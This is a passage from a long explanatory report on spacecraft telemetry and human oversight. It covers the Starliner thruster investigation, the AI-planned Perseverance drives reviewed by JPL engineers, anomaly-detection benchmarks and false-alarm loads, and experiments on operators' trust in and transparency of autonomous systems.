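NASA and Boeing now had to decide whether the astronauts could go home in Starliner. Nobody could take the failed thrusters apart in orbit, and they would burn up on the way back. The telemetry was still too sparse, but engineers had two ways of adding to it.

In July 2024, engineers at NASA's White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico ground-tested a thruster that Boeing had built for a later Starliner, identical to those that had lost thrust in flight. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) explains that the team added longer and more frequent pulses to get closer to the heat of the flight, and that this reproduced the loss of thrust. The tests also pointed to a part that engineers had not suspected enough, a Teflon seal inside the valve that lets oxidizer into the thruster. The seal had swollen and bulged into the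 path of the flow.

The tests could not show that the same thing had happened in space, as Steve Stich, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, said at the time. The Space Review reported that the thrusters in orbit had developed problems at different temperatures and after different numbers of pulses, and that it was not clear how much each factor had contributed. Faster telemetry from the approach would have helped, because engineers could have compared the pressure curve from the flight with the one from the test stand.

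The team also fired Starliner's own thrusters while it was docked. Inverse's *A Weird Final Test for Boeing’s Starliner Uncovered the Likely Cause* describes a test of seven, including four of the five that had failed. The team began with quarter-second pulses and checked the chamber pressures. It then fired each thruster for about 1.2 seconds and used the space station's guidance system to measure how hard it pushed the station. All seven gave normal readings.

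This was a clever check because it did not depend on the sensor in question. If the sensor shows low pressure but the thruster pushes the station normally, the sensor is probably wrong. If the push is also weak, the fault is probably in the thruster. Engineers on the earlier flights had no such check, although a spacecraft's own motion sensors can provide a rougher version of it in free flight.

However, the test took place after the thrusters had cooled, so it did not show how they would behave after dozens of hot pulses on the way home. The good readings did show that the damage was at least partly reversible, and they supported the theory that heat was to blame. By August, Boeing's managers were convinced that they understood the problem well enough to bring the crew back, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA was not convinced, and Ken Bowersox, its head of space operations, said that nobody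 knew how much Starliner could use its thrusters during the return before running into a problem, The Space Review reported.

Starliner came back empty in September after 93 days in space, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. The caution proved wise because a thruster on Starliner's capsule itself failed to fire during the descent, a risk nobody had been debating. That left only one thruster to control motion around one axis, and the investigators concluded that losing it too would have killed any crew aboard.

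### What the investigators settled

NASA chartered an independent investigation team in February 2025. The team finished that November, and NASA released the report on 19 February 2026. The report is just over 300 pages long and contains 61 recommendations. Its section on organisation draws on 66 interviews. NASA blacked out many technical details about the thrusters and helium leaks, and most of the hardware pictures, so outside engineers cannot fully check the technical argument.

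SpaceQ's extracts and New Space Economy's summary give the following picture of the four main technical problems.

| Problem | Most probable cause | What helped to identify it | What remained open in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five service module thrusters shut down | Heat turned some of the oxidizer to vapour, and a swollen seal blocked the flow | Flight telemetry and tests of a spare thruster | How the causes combined, and why one thruster never recovered |
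| One capsule thruster failed during descent | Corrosion from an acid that forms when leftover propellant meets carbon dioxide | Inspection of the returned hardware, and chemical analysis | The corrosion was still only the leading theory |
| Helium leaked from seven of eight manifolds | The oxidizer damaged the seals, which were also a poor fit | Study of the materials and the seal design | Little about the cause |
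| The engines for leaving orbit had too little backup | A design flaw that dated from early development | A review of the design before launch | How to prevent similar oversights |

Telemetry was of no use for the last problem. Starliner was supposed to be able to leave orbit after any two failures. It could do so after any one, but a second might have prevented it. Flight data would not have shown this until the failures happened, and engineers had missed it in several reviews, partly because they were checking complicated diagrams by hand.

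Investigators can learn a lot from two slow channels when a fault lasts, as they did with B1A3, the thruster that never recovered. When the team fired it again, the temperatures suggested that the valve had opened, but the heating expected from combustion did not follow, and the chamber pressure stayed below a tenth of its normal level. Most likely, the valve opened but no oxidizer came through. The investigators considered debris or a broken seal as possible causes, and New Space Economy describes a severe version of the swelling seen in the other thrusters as highly probable. The thruster was destroyed, so the cause will probably never be confirmed.

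Ground tests before the flights had hidden the heat problem. To save time, engineers had actively cooled the thrusters between test runs, so the tests did not reproduce the heat that builds up in space when several thrusters fire in quick succession. The tests also left out the heat from the larger engines next to the thrusters. Even perfect test records could have given no warning, because the tests never created the conditions in which the thrusters failed.

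The investigators named three root causes, none of which was a hardware fault. NASA's hands-off approach to the contract limited what it knew about the spacecraft, Boeing's systems engineering and supervision of subcontractors were weak, and the culture in NASA's programme put its suppliers' success ahead of technical rigour. Engineers told the investigators that they had too little time to analyse the data during the flight. According to Spaceflight Now, one person said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed".

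Technical work continued after the report, and in June 2026 a member of NASA's independent safety panel said the teams had closed 22 of the flight's 28 anomalies (Spaceflight Now, *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*, 2026). Overheating in the housings around the thrusters was still delaying the next flight.

By October, according to Emily B, engineers had concluded that the physical cause was vaporized oxidizer and swollen seals, which a design and manufacturing defect had failed to hold in place. Boeing is adding heat barriers, parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and software that fires the thrusters less often. In ground tests, these changes lowered the thrusters' temperature by about 100 °F (56 °C). Boeing also plans to redesign the seal and increase the flight recorder's recording rate. An uncrewed Starliner is due to launch in January 2027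 and a crewed one in mid-2028, more than eight years after Starliner's thrusters first failed in orbit.

### What better data would have changed

Better records would have helped in some of these cases much more than in others.

| Failure | Would better records have shortened the search for the cause? | What they would not have fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | Very likely; even a few minutes of telemetry could have eliminated most of the candidates | The fault in the software |
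| Columbia, 2003 | Somewhat; investigators had to wait almost seven weeks for the tape | Managers' failure to pursue pictures of the wing |
| DART, 2005 | Probably not by much | A known error that the project left in place, and the lack of an uplink |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | Probably not by much | Poor models of the parachute, and no check for an impossible altitude |
| Ingenuity, 2024 | Yes, if the data had covered the landing | A navigation method that did not suit smooth sand |
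| Starliner, 2019 to 2024 | Probably, and perhaps by years | Unrealistic heat tests, and a willingness to fly with unexplained failures |

Starliner is the hardest case to judge. Full-rate pressure curves from the 2019 or 2022 flights would have made it difficult to blame the sensors, and engineers might have found the heat problem before the first crewed flight. That would have spared NASA and Boeing at least two years of work based on the wrong assumption.

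Boeing reproduced the loss of thrust on the ground within about six weeks of the crewed flight, once it tested a thruster under hotter conditions. It could have run much the same test after the 2022 flight. The 2024 team had newer flight data to guide it, but the programme had known since before the first flight that the thrusters might overheat. In 2022 it lacked a strong enough reason to run the test. Better logging would have provided one, and so would a rule that no crew flies until somebody has explained every failed thruster. The rule seems more reliable, because it would also cover failures that the logs miss.

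NASA was also slow to record the mishap in its own files. Its most serious category, Type A, covers mishaps that cause more than $2 million in damage or involve an unexpected loss of controlled flight. The loss of control in June 2024 appears to fit, and Isaacman said the eventual costs exceeded the $2 million threshold a hundredfold. But NASA did not declare a mishap at the time. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced that choice, and that the programme had at first investigated itself.

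Declaring a mishap puts the event into NASA's mishap database, where engineers on other projects can find it. The investigators warned that leaving it out would harm transparency, trust and learning within the agency. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, argued that a prompt declaration would also have helped during the flight by making clear who had the authority to decide how the crew would return. NASA made the declaration in February 2026, 20 months after Starliner lost control.

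## How do people use telemetry to oversee spacecraft in flight?

An investigation can only help later flights. People can influence a flight in progress by approving an action before the spacecraft takes it, by supervising the action and stepping in if it goes wrong, or by reviewing it afterwards and changing the next plan.

People can approve an action at any distance as long as it can wait, but they have to decide from a forecast. Supervision requires fresh telemetry, a working uplink and enough time to wait for a radio contact, for the signal to reach Earth, for people to notice and decide, and for a command to travel back. Review needs only a good record, but it comes too late to change what happened.

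Suppose that controllers have continuous contact and take two minutes to notice a problem and choose a command. The distance and the length of the event then decide whether they can help (illustrative figures):

| Place | Time to intervene | Six-minute landing | Drive of two and a half hours | Battery that drains over two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2 minutes | Possible | Possible | Possible |
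| Mars, at 362 million km | 42 minutes | Too late | Possible if the trouble develops slowly | Possible |
| Neptune | About 8 hours | Too late | Too late | Possible |

A spacecraft's downlink schedule can delay telemetry, as distance does. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes JPL software that monitors SMAP, a NASA satellite that measures soil moisture. SMAP orbits the Earth, so its signal takes only milliseconds to arrive, but the software processes telemetry in 70-minute batches to match the satellite's downlink schedule. A reading may therefore be over an hour old when anyone sees it, which can be longer than the wait for a reading from Mars.

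For events that are too fast to supervise, people can approve a rule in advance, and the spacecraft then makes the final decision within the limits they set. In JPL's exercise, for example, the six operators let the onboard detector determine whether to photograph a plume.

### What a crew can do

A crew on board has no signal delay. The crew can look out of the window, operate equipment by hand and sometimes repair it. During the Apollo 11 landing in 1969, Neil Armstrong saw that the automatic guidance was taking the lander towards a field of boulders, which nobody in Houston could see, so he flew past it. But engineers in Houston also helped during the landing, when they recognized alarms from an overloaded computer and advised the crew to continue.

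That advice arrived in time because a signal takes only 1.3 seconds to travel from the Earth to the Moon. A crew landing on Mars would have to interpret a similar alarm without help from Earth. The crew would need some of the tools that ground teams have now, such as a display of which equipment the software has disabled and why, and a way to restore that equipment. On Starliner, Wilmore flew the spacecraft by hand while people on the ground dealt with the disabled thrusters. Near Mars, the crew would have to do both jobs. A few astronauts who also need sleep can't watch thousands of channels, so they would depend more on automatic alarms than a control centre does.

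### Approving a route planned by an AI model

The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes that Claude, a commercial AI model from Anthropic, had planned on Earth. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first drives on another world planned by artificial intelligence.

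Human drivers normally plan the rover's route by studying images and terrain data and placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover picks up new instructions. For the two December drives, Claude placed the waypoints, using slope data and the bedrock, boulders and sand ripples it identified in orbital images. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, revised it several times, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

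Before sending the commands, JPL's engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a software replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the same simulation, which the mission uses every day, checks the rover's projected positions and hazards along the route. The engineers used the simulated outcome, the "predict" described earlier, to decide whether to send the commands.

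The two accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL's page describes a route created "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic reports that the rover drivers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The drivers used ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, to divide the route more finely in one narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Both accounts can be true if JPL means only the first draft. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look good, so its admission that people corrected the route is more believable.

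The reviewers could make that correction because they had information the planner lacked. A simulation might have missed the problem, since it can only test a route against the terrain someone has entered.

Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability. A planner that produced a dangerous route once in every 20 drives would still complete two drives safely 90% of the time. Neither account compares the routes with those human drivers would have chosen, or describes how closely the telemetry from Mars matched the simulation. The engineers' claim that the method will halve planning time is an estimate.

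Controllers on Earth could have prevented only accidents that developed slowly. The rover's second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 1.6 metres per minute. Anthropic gives the distance to Mars as 362 million kilometres, which a signal takes 20 minutes to travel each way. Even if controllers had replied instantly, the rover would have covered about 66 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving an order to stop. Its own navigation software therefore has to steer around obstacles between waypoints, and the drivers see the results later.

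### Limits, rules and learned detectors

Even when there is time to intervene, someone has to notice the problem, usually with the help of fixed alarm limits. For illustration, a battery's limits might trigger a yellow warning at 35 °C and a red one at 45 °C. In 2018, Hundman and colleagues described limits as the most widely used method in the industry, because they need little computing, suit almost any channel and are easy to understand. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues reported in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (2024) that spacecraft engineers still typically relied on limits and known fault patterns, and found the more complicated anomalies by hand.

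A limit check misses any fault that keeps readings within the limits. If a heater sticks on and keeps the battery at 30 °C while the spacecraft is in shadow, no alarm goes off, even though the battery should have cooled to 10 °C. A rule check can catch this by comparing channels with each other or with commands. For example, a rule might require the temperature to start falling within 20 minutes of a command to switch the heater off.

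Rules can also separate planned events from faults. In ESA's data, a computer reset that follows a command is a normal event, while the same reset without a command is an anomaly. On an autonomous spacecraft, the command may have come from the onboard planner. Ground software then needs the planner's record, or it will report planned resets as faults.

Engineers have to write every rule and update it as the spacecraft ages. A learned detector instead builds its own model of normal behaviour from past telemetry. JPL's Telemanom, the software that Hundman and colleagues tested on SMAP, works as follows:

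1. A neural network predicts a channel's next value from its last 250 values and from information about recent commands. Each channel has its own network, so engineers can see which channel caused an alarm.
2. The software measures how far each prediction was from the real value and smooths these errors, because even normal jumps in a signal are hard to predict exactly.
3. It sets a threshold by looking for a level that separates a few large errors from the rest, and flags the errors above it.
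4. It drops flagged errors that do not stand out enough from the next largest one.

Hundman and colleagues give an example of the last step. Two flagged errors peak at 0.0140 and 0.0107, and the largest ordinary error is 0.0099. The error falls 23% from the first peak to the second, but only 7% from the second peak to the largest ordinary error. If the required drop is 10%, the software keeps the first alarm and cancels the second.

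This step greatly reduced false alarms in JPL's test on 105 known anomalies from SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity. Without it, the detector caught 85% of the anomalies, but only 49% of its alarms were real. With it, the detector caught 80% of the anomalies (84), and 87.5% of its alarms were real, with about 12 false alarms.

The detector caught 86% of the anomalies on SMAP but only 69% on Curiosity. Hundman and colleagues attribute the gap to the rover's more varied work, some of which did not appear in the training data. Anomalies on a spacecraft that writes its own schedule would probably be harder to detect for the same reason.

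### Scores on public data

Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches. JPL published its test data, usually called SMAP and MSL after the two missions, and other researchers have used them widely to compare detectors. The test covered only the five days around each anomaly and left out channels with no anomalies, and Hundman and colleagues called the 87.5% precision overly optimistic compared with real use. In a pilot that began in October 2017 and covered more than 700 of SMAP's channels, the software found several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms remained a major obstacle to adopting it.

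Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, criticized the data more fundamentally. They called an anomaly trivial if a single line of standard code could find it. In about half of the NASA examples, the signal changes by many orders of magnitude, which they considered beyond trivial. In others, a varying signal suddenly becomes constant, so a program could find the anomaly by looking for three identical values in a row. They considered perhaps 10% of the examples even mildly challenging.

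Wu and Keogh's other complaints concern the labels. In three of the NASA series, a single anomaly covers more than half of the test data. Since a detector usually gets credit for any overlap, one alarm at a random moment would count as correct more than half the time. They also believe that all the popular datasets contain wrong labels, although their clearest examples come from data published by Yahoo. In some datasets, too many anomalies fall near the end of a recording, so a detector could find them by guessing that location.

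An anomaly that is easy to detect may still be a serious fault, and a detector should find it. But tests made up of easy anomalies cannot show whether a complicated detector is better than a simple one. *Position* (2024), a critique of this field, found that simple methods beat leading deep-learning models on both the SMAP and MSL data.

ESA's benchmark is a response to this criticism. Engineers and machine-learning specialists labelled telemetry from two real missions lasting 14 and 3.5 years, with more than 700 million data points each. Less than 2% of the points belong to labelled events. ESA removed the names of the missions and channels, so a detector cannot use information about what a channel measures.

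The main score, F0.5, combines precision (P) and recall (R) but gives more weight to precision, because false alarms take up engineers' time:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The best detector on six channels of Mission 1 was a version of Telemanom, with a precision of 99.9% and a recall of 42.4%. Its F0.5 score was 1.25 × 0.999 × 0.424 / (0.25 × 0.999 + 0.424) = 0.786, even though it missed more than half of the events. On all of the mission's channels, its recall rose to 87%, but its precision fell to 5% after a correction that penalizes detectors for flagging long stretches of normal data. More channels give more chances for a false alarm, and Kotowski and colleagues found that false alarms often spread to irrelevant channels because the channels are strongly connected.

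Two papers from 2026 report much better results on the full data. Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, trained neural networks on labelled examples. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, used no labels and retrained their detectors every month on the previous month's data.

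| Best F0.5 score | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, 6 or 11 channels | 0.786 | 0.949 |
| Kotowski and colleagues, all channels | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, all channels | 0.781 | 0.279 |
| Alcarria and colleagues, all channels | 0.700 | 0.698 |

The tests split the data differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The figures from Nguyen and colleagues also need confirmation, because one row of their results appears unchanged under both missions and their accuracy values don't fit the formula they give.

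Alcarria and colleagues' method caught only 41% of the events on Mission 1. On Mission 2 it caught 62%, but it also flagged about a fifth of the normal data, which no control room could tolerate without further filtering. They chose a different kind of detector for each mission after studying the complete recordings, which operators of a new satellite would not have. Two of the eight authors work for GMV, a company that helped fund the research.

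A high score on Mission 2 may not mean that a detector is good at finding faults, because the data contain 613 rare but normal events, such as manoeuvres and calibrations, and only 31 anomalies. The difference matters to operators, who would not want an alarm for every planned manoeuvre. None of the detectors in ESA's original tests could explicitly tell the two apart, so the main scores give credit for finding either. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) points out that ESA's competition, which uses data from Mission 1, doesn't distinguish between them either.

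The highest scores for detecting anomalies come from tests on telemetry from OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite that flew from 2019 to 2024 to test new software. *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) provides 2,123 short pieces of this telemetry from nine channels. The best neural network in the study reached 96.3% precision and 92.9% recall, with four false alarms and eight missed anomalies in 529 test pieces.

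But engineers had picked out these pieces as interesting, and a fifth of them were anomalous. The network raised false alarms on 4 of the 416 normal pieces, or about 1%. If only one piece in 100 were anomalous, the same error rates would produce about as many false alarms as correct ones, and precision would fall from 96% to 49%.

### The alarm load of a large constellation

This effect becomes a practical problem when one team looks after many satellites. Suppose that a company operates 1,000 satellites and that each has a 1% chance of a fault on any day. The detector catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy satellites (all figures illustrative):

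- Faulty satellites: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, of which the detector catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5.
- Healthy satellites: 990, of which the detector flags 990 × 0.02 = 19.8.
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 32%.

So only a third of the alarms are real, although the detector seems accurate. If each takes half an hour to check, the team will spend nearly 10 hours a day investigating healthy satellites, and it will still miss a fault every two days on average. Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

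| Change | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Catch 99% of faults | 9.9 | 19.8 | 33% |
| Cut the false alarm rate to 0.2% | 9.5 | 2.0 | 83% |
| Reduce the daily chance of a fault to 0.1% | 0.95 | 20.0 | 5% |

Lowering the false alarm rate greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while catching more faults barely increases it. The share falls as satellites become more reliable, because real faults become rarer but false alarms continue.

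The example also assumes one test per satellite per day. If the detector instead tested 100 independent channels separately each day, with a 2% false alarm rate for each, about 87% of healthy satellites (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) would produce at least one false alarm on any given day.

Operators can reduce the load by grouping alarms. Alcarria and colleagues merge alarms less than six hours apart, following advice from satellite operations centres. Telemanom can also learn to ignore weak alarms on a channel that raises them often. This is risky with an intermittent fault, such as the loose connector in the earlier example, because it would produce the frequent, similar alarms that this filter removes.

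The Aerospace Corporation and Google Public Sector are working on a prototype tool for constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace, Google apply AI to satellite anomaly detection for LEO constellations* explains that data on spacecraft, instruments and ground networks often sit in separate systems, so operators have to compare them by hand to tell a real fault from a passing disturbance. The tool shows the data in a single display and links unusual signals to recent events.

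A later article, Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*, describes the tool as "agentic", meaning that it can carry out several steps of an investigation on its own. The developers claim that it recognizes patterns that fixed limits would miss and will help engineers find root causes faster. They also say that operators will still judge its recommendations and choose the response. Neither article gives performance figures. The most useful would be the number of false alarms per day and the time engineers take to find a known fault with and without the tool.

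### Explaining alarms raised on board

A learned detector can also run on the spacecraft itself, as part of its fault protection. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) notes that such a detector could start a recovery while the spacecraft is out of contact with Earth. In that case, people approve the possible responses in advance and review the outcome afterward, so they need to know why the detector raised the alarm.

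In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) propose a way to explain an alarm briefly. The team, from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA, used telemetry from the four reaction wheels of an ESA Earth-observing satellite. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network was trained only on normal data, so it reconstructs abnormal data poorly, and a large error triggers the alarm.

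After an alarm, additional software reduces the values inside the network to 50 numbers and compares these with 50 clusters found in earlier data. For each cluster, the software stores how often it has contained each type of known disturbance, such as a spike, an offset or a sudden step. Suppose a new alarm belongs to cluster A with 80% probability and to cluster B with 20%, and offsets made up 90% of the cases in A and 30% in B (illustrative figures). The chance that the disturbance is an offset is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%. Capelli and colleagues call the resulting list of probabilities a "peephole".

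The detector was almost perfect on five types of artificial disturbance, but the team made these as strong, on average, as the normal signal. Early bearing wear would probably be harder to detect. The peepholes identified most types well when the disturbance affected all four wheels, but less well when it affected only one.

They did worse at identifying the faulty wheel. They usually picked the right one for spikes and random noise, but for the other types they were strongly biased towards the first wheel. An operator or a recovery program that relied on this might switch off a healthy wheel and keep the faulty one. Capelli and colleagues fairly count discovering the bias as a benefit of their method, since a plain alarm would not have revealed it. But they could see the bias only because they had created the faults and knew which wheel each one affected.

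The explanations also don't show whether the motor or its sensor is at fault, because "offset" describes only the shape of a signal. The probabilities always add up to 100% across the known types, so a new kind of fault will still receive one of the familiar labels. For the one real anomaly shown in the paper, the peephole indicated an offset or a step, which agreed with the telemetry. Capelli and colleagues claim the method needs little extra computing power but give no measurements, and they have not tested it in orbit or with operators.

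False alarms would remain a concern. The team set the detector to flag fewer than one in 1,000 normal windows of data, each containing 16 samples. If, for illustration, a satellite took one sample per second and the windows did not overlap, it would check 5,400 windows a day and could raise up to five false alarms. Each one might interrupt the satellite's work needlessly if it started a recovery. Designers could require several abnormal windows in a row before the satellite acts, but it would then respond more slowly to real faults.

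## Does more information lead people to trust autonomy correctly?

Anyone who receives an alarm from a satellite or a new schedule from an onboard planner has to decide whether to act on it. Experiments, mostly with simulated drones and ground vehicles, suggest that people accept good advice more often when they can see the reasons behind it. Those reasons are less reliable in helping people reject bad advice, and they sometimes lead people to trust a system too much.

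### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match trust. A controller might trust an automated planner but be too busy to set it up, or doubt it and use it anyway because planning by hand would take all week.

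People misuse automation when they rely on it inappropriately, and disuse it when they reject it even though it could help them. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. A few small letters on the satellite receiver's display indicated that it had lost its signal. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

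Lee and See hold that trust should be calibrated to what the automation can do and should have good resolution, meaning it changes noticeably when the automation's ability changes. Someone who trusts a planner about equally whether it is right 60% or 95% of the time has poor resolution. Trust should also be specific to the function and the moment. A team might have good reason to trust a spacecraft's planner to manage the battery but not its plume detector to find faint plumes. The Ingenuity helicopter's navigation deserved more trust over rocky ground than over smooth sand.

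People can base their trust on performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these can be fragile, according to Lee and See, and performance alone can also mislead people. Someone who saw only Remote Agent's second run, which succeeded even though the deadlock error was still in the code, would have trusted it too much.

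### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires that, for example, ask people to rate how deceptive a system is on a seven-point scale. To tell whether that trust is justified, researchers also have to compare each decision people made with whether the automation was right that time.

Suppose that a planner makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. An operator accepts 75 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones (illustrative figures):

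- Correct acceptance: 75 / 80 = 94%.
- Correct rejection: 5 / 20 = 25%.

This operator accepts 90 proposals out of 100 and would probably report high trust on a questionnaire, which sounds reasonable for a planner that is usually right. But three out of four wrong proposals get through. The operator also makes only 80 good decisions (75 + 5), the same number as someone who accepts everything without looking:

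| Operator | Right proposals accepted, of 80 | Wrong proposals rejected, of 20 | Good decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| The operator above | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 proposals at random | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Checks well | 72 | 16 | 88 |

The operator who accepts 80 at random does worst, even though their acceptance rate exactly matches how often the planner is right. So the overall acceptance rate is also a poor measure of calibration.

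The table counts all mistakes equally. On a spacecraft, accepting a wrong proposal may be far worse than rejecting a right one, which might only mean losing an observation. If it is ten times as bad, the operator in the example does less harm by checking proposals (15 × 10 + 5 = 155 units) than by accepting them all (20 × 10 = 200 units).

Many experiments summarize these results with two numbers from signal detection theory. H is the share of right proposals that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong ones. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

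d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The first number, d′, measures how well a person tells right proposals from wrong ones, and zero means no better than guessing. The second, c, measures bias, and a negative value means a tendency to accept proposals. The operator in the example has a d′ of 1.53 − 0.67 = 0.86 and a c of −1.10. The operator who checks well has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of −0.22.

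Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, list another outcome that these numbers leave out, in which an operator correctly rejects a wrong proposal but then replaces it with another wrong action. This can't happen in most experiments because they offer only two plans, but a flight controller usually has many options.

The hardest measurement problem is that errors can be rare. If people reject 5 of 20 wrong proposals (25%), their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. If the planner were wrong only once in 1,000 proposals, a team would need about 20,000 proposals to see 20 errors. The practical alternative is to plant errors in simulations.

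People who score as more complacent on a questionnaire can even be better at catching automation failures. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure complacency about automation. In one condition, people with high scores caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Lee and See suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

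### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, divide the information that a display can give about an autonomous system into three levels. For a planner at Triton, it might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows | Example (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and what it intends to do | Mapping paused; cameras turning to a plume |
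| 2 | Why | Detector score 0.91, threshold 0.80; no later flyby can see this spot |
| 3 | What it expects, and with what uncertainty | 70% chance of a usable picture; battery at 45% afterwards, give or take 5 points |

The levels provide different kinds of information, so an operator may not need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time could manage with just the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also stress that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency. Users should trust a system less if a display shows that the system is unreliable, so an experiment that reports only higher trust hasn't shown that the display works.

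### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested displays based on these levels. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

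*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reports the results from which the following table is calculated. The last column combines the two rates, based on five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

| What the display showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions overall |
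|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| The plan and the reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the plan did little better than the 63% they would have scored by always accepting the first choice. Adding reasons helped participants judge both right and wrong advice. Adding a note about uncertainty, such as a warning that nobody knew how fog would affect speed, mainly helped them reject wrong advice. Workload and decision time did not increase.

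These results are encouraging, but each participant saw only three wrong recommendations with each display. The supporting information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Spacecraft operators often can't count on that. If a faulty sensor reports that the storage is full, the planner will skip an observation and the display will show full storage as the reason, which will look sound.

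*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which the displayed reasons could be wrong. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds each time to choose between two unmanned vehicles. Software gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and avoiding detection. A fuller display also showed which conditions the software had included and how they changed each vehicle's scores. If the software had left out rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, and a participant could notice this by checking the map.

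The effect sizes below are partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation in a result that the display accounts for after setting aside other factors in the analysis. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Measure | Effect of the fuller display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | More | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | No detectable change | n/a |
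| Telling right advice from wrong (d′) | Better | 0.16 |
| Tendency to agree (c) | Stronger | 0.18 |
| Time taken for correct decisions | Shorter | 0.09 |
| Perceived workload | Lower | 0.07 |
| Trust rating | Higher | 0.05 |

The stronger tendency to agree partly follows from the formula for c, which falls whenever people accept more right advice and just as much wrong advice, so it doesn't prove that they became careless. It is more worrying that they rejected no more of the wrong advice, even though the fuller display contained the evidence of each mistake. Some of them may not have had time to find that evidence. They also couldn't reject every recommendation with a mistake in its chart, because the software sometimes made a small error and still chose the right vehicle.

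*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also summarizes reviews published since 2020, which generally associate transparency with better decisions about automation, without extra workload or delay. In several other experiments with unmanned vehicles, transparency likewise helped mostly by leading people to accept right advice they would otherwise have rejected.

### Explanations that mislead

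In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published three studies in which students looked at pictures of terrain and decided, with an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. That explanation led them to trust and use the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

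An explanation can make a failure seem understood and therefore harmless. Something similar may have happened when engineers blamed faulty sensors for Starliner's early thruster failures.

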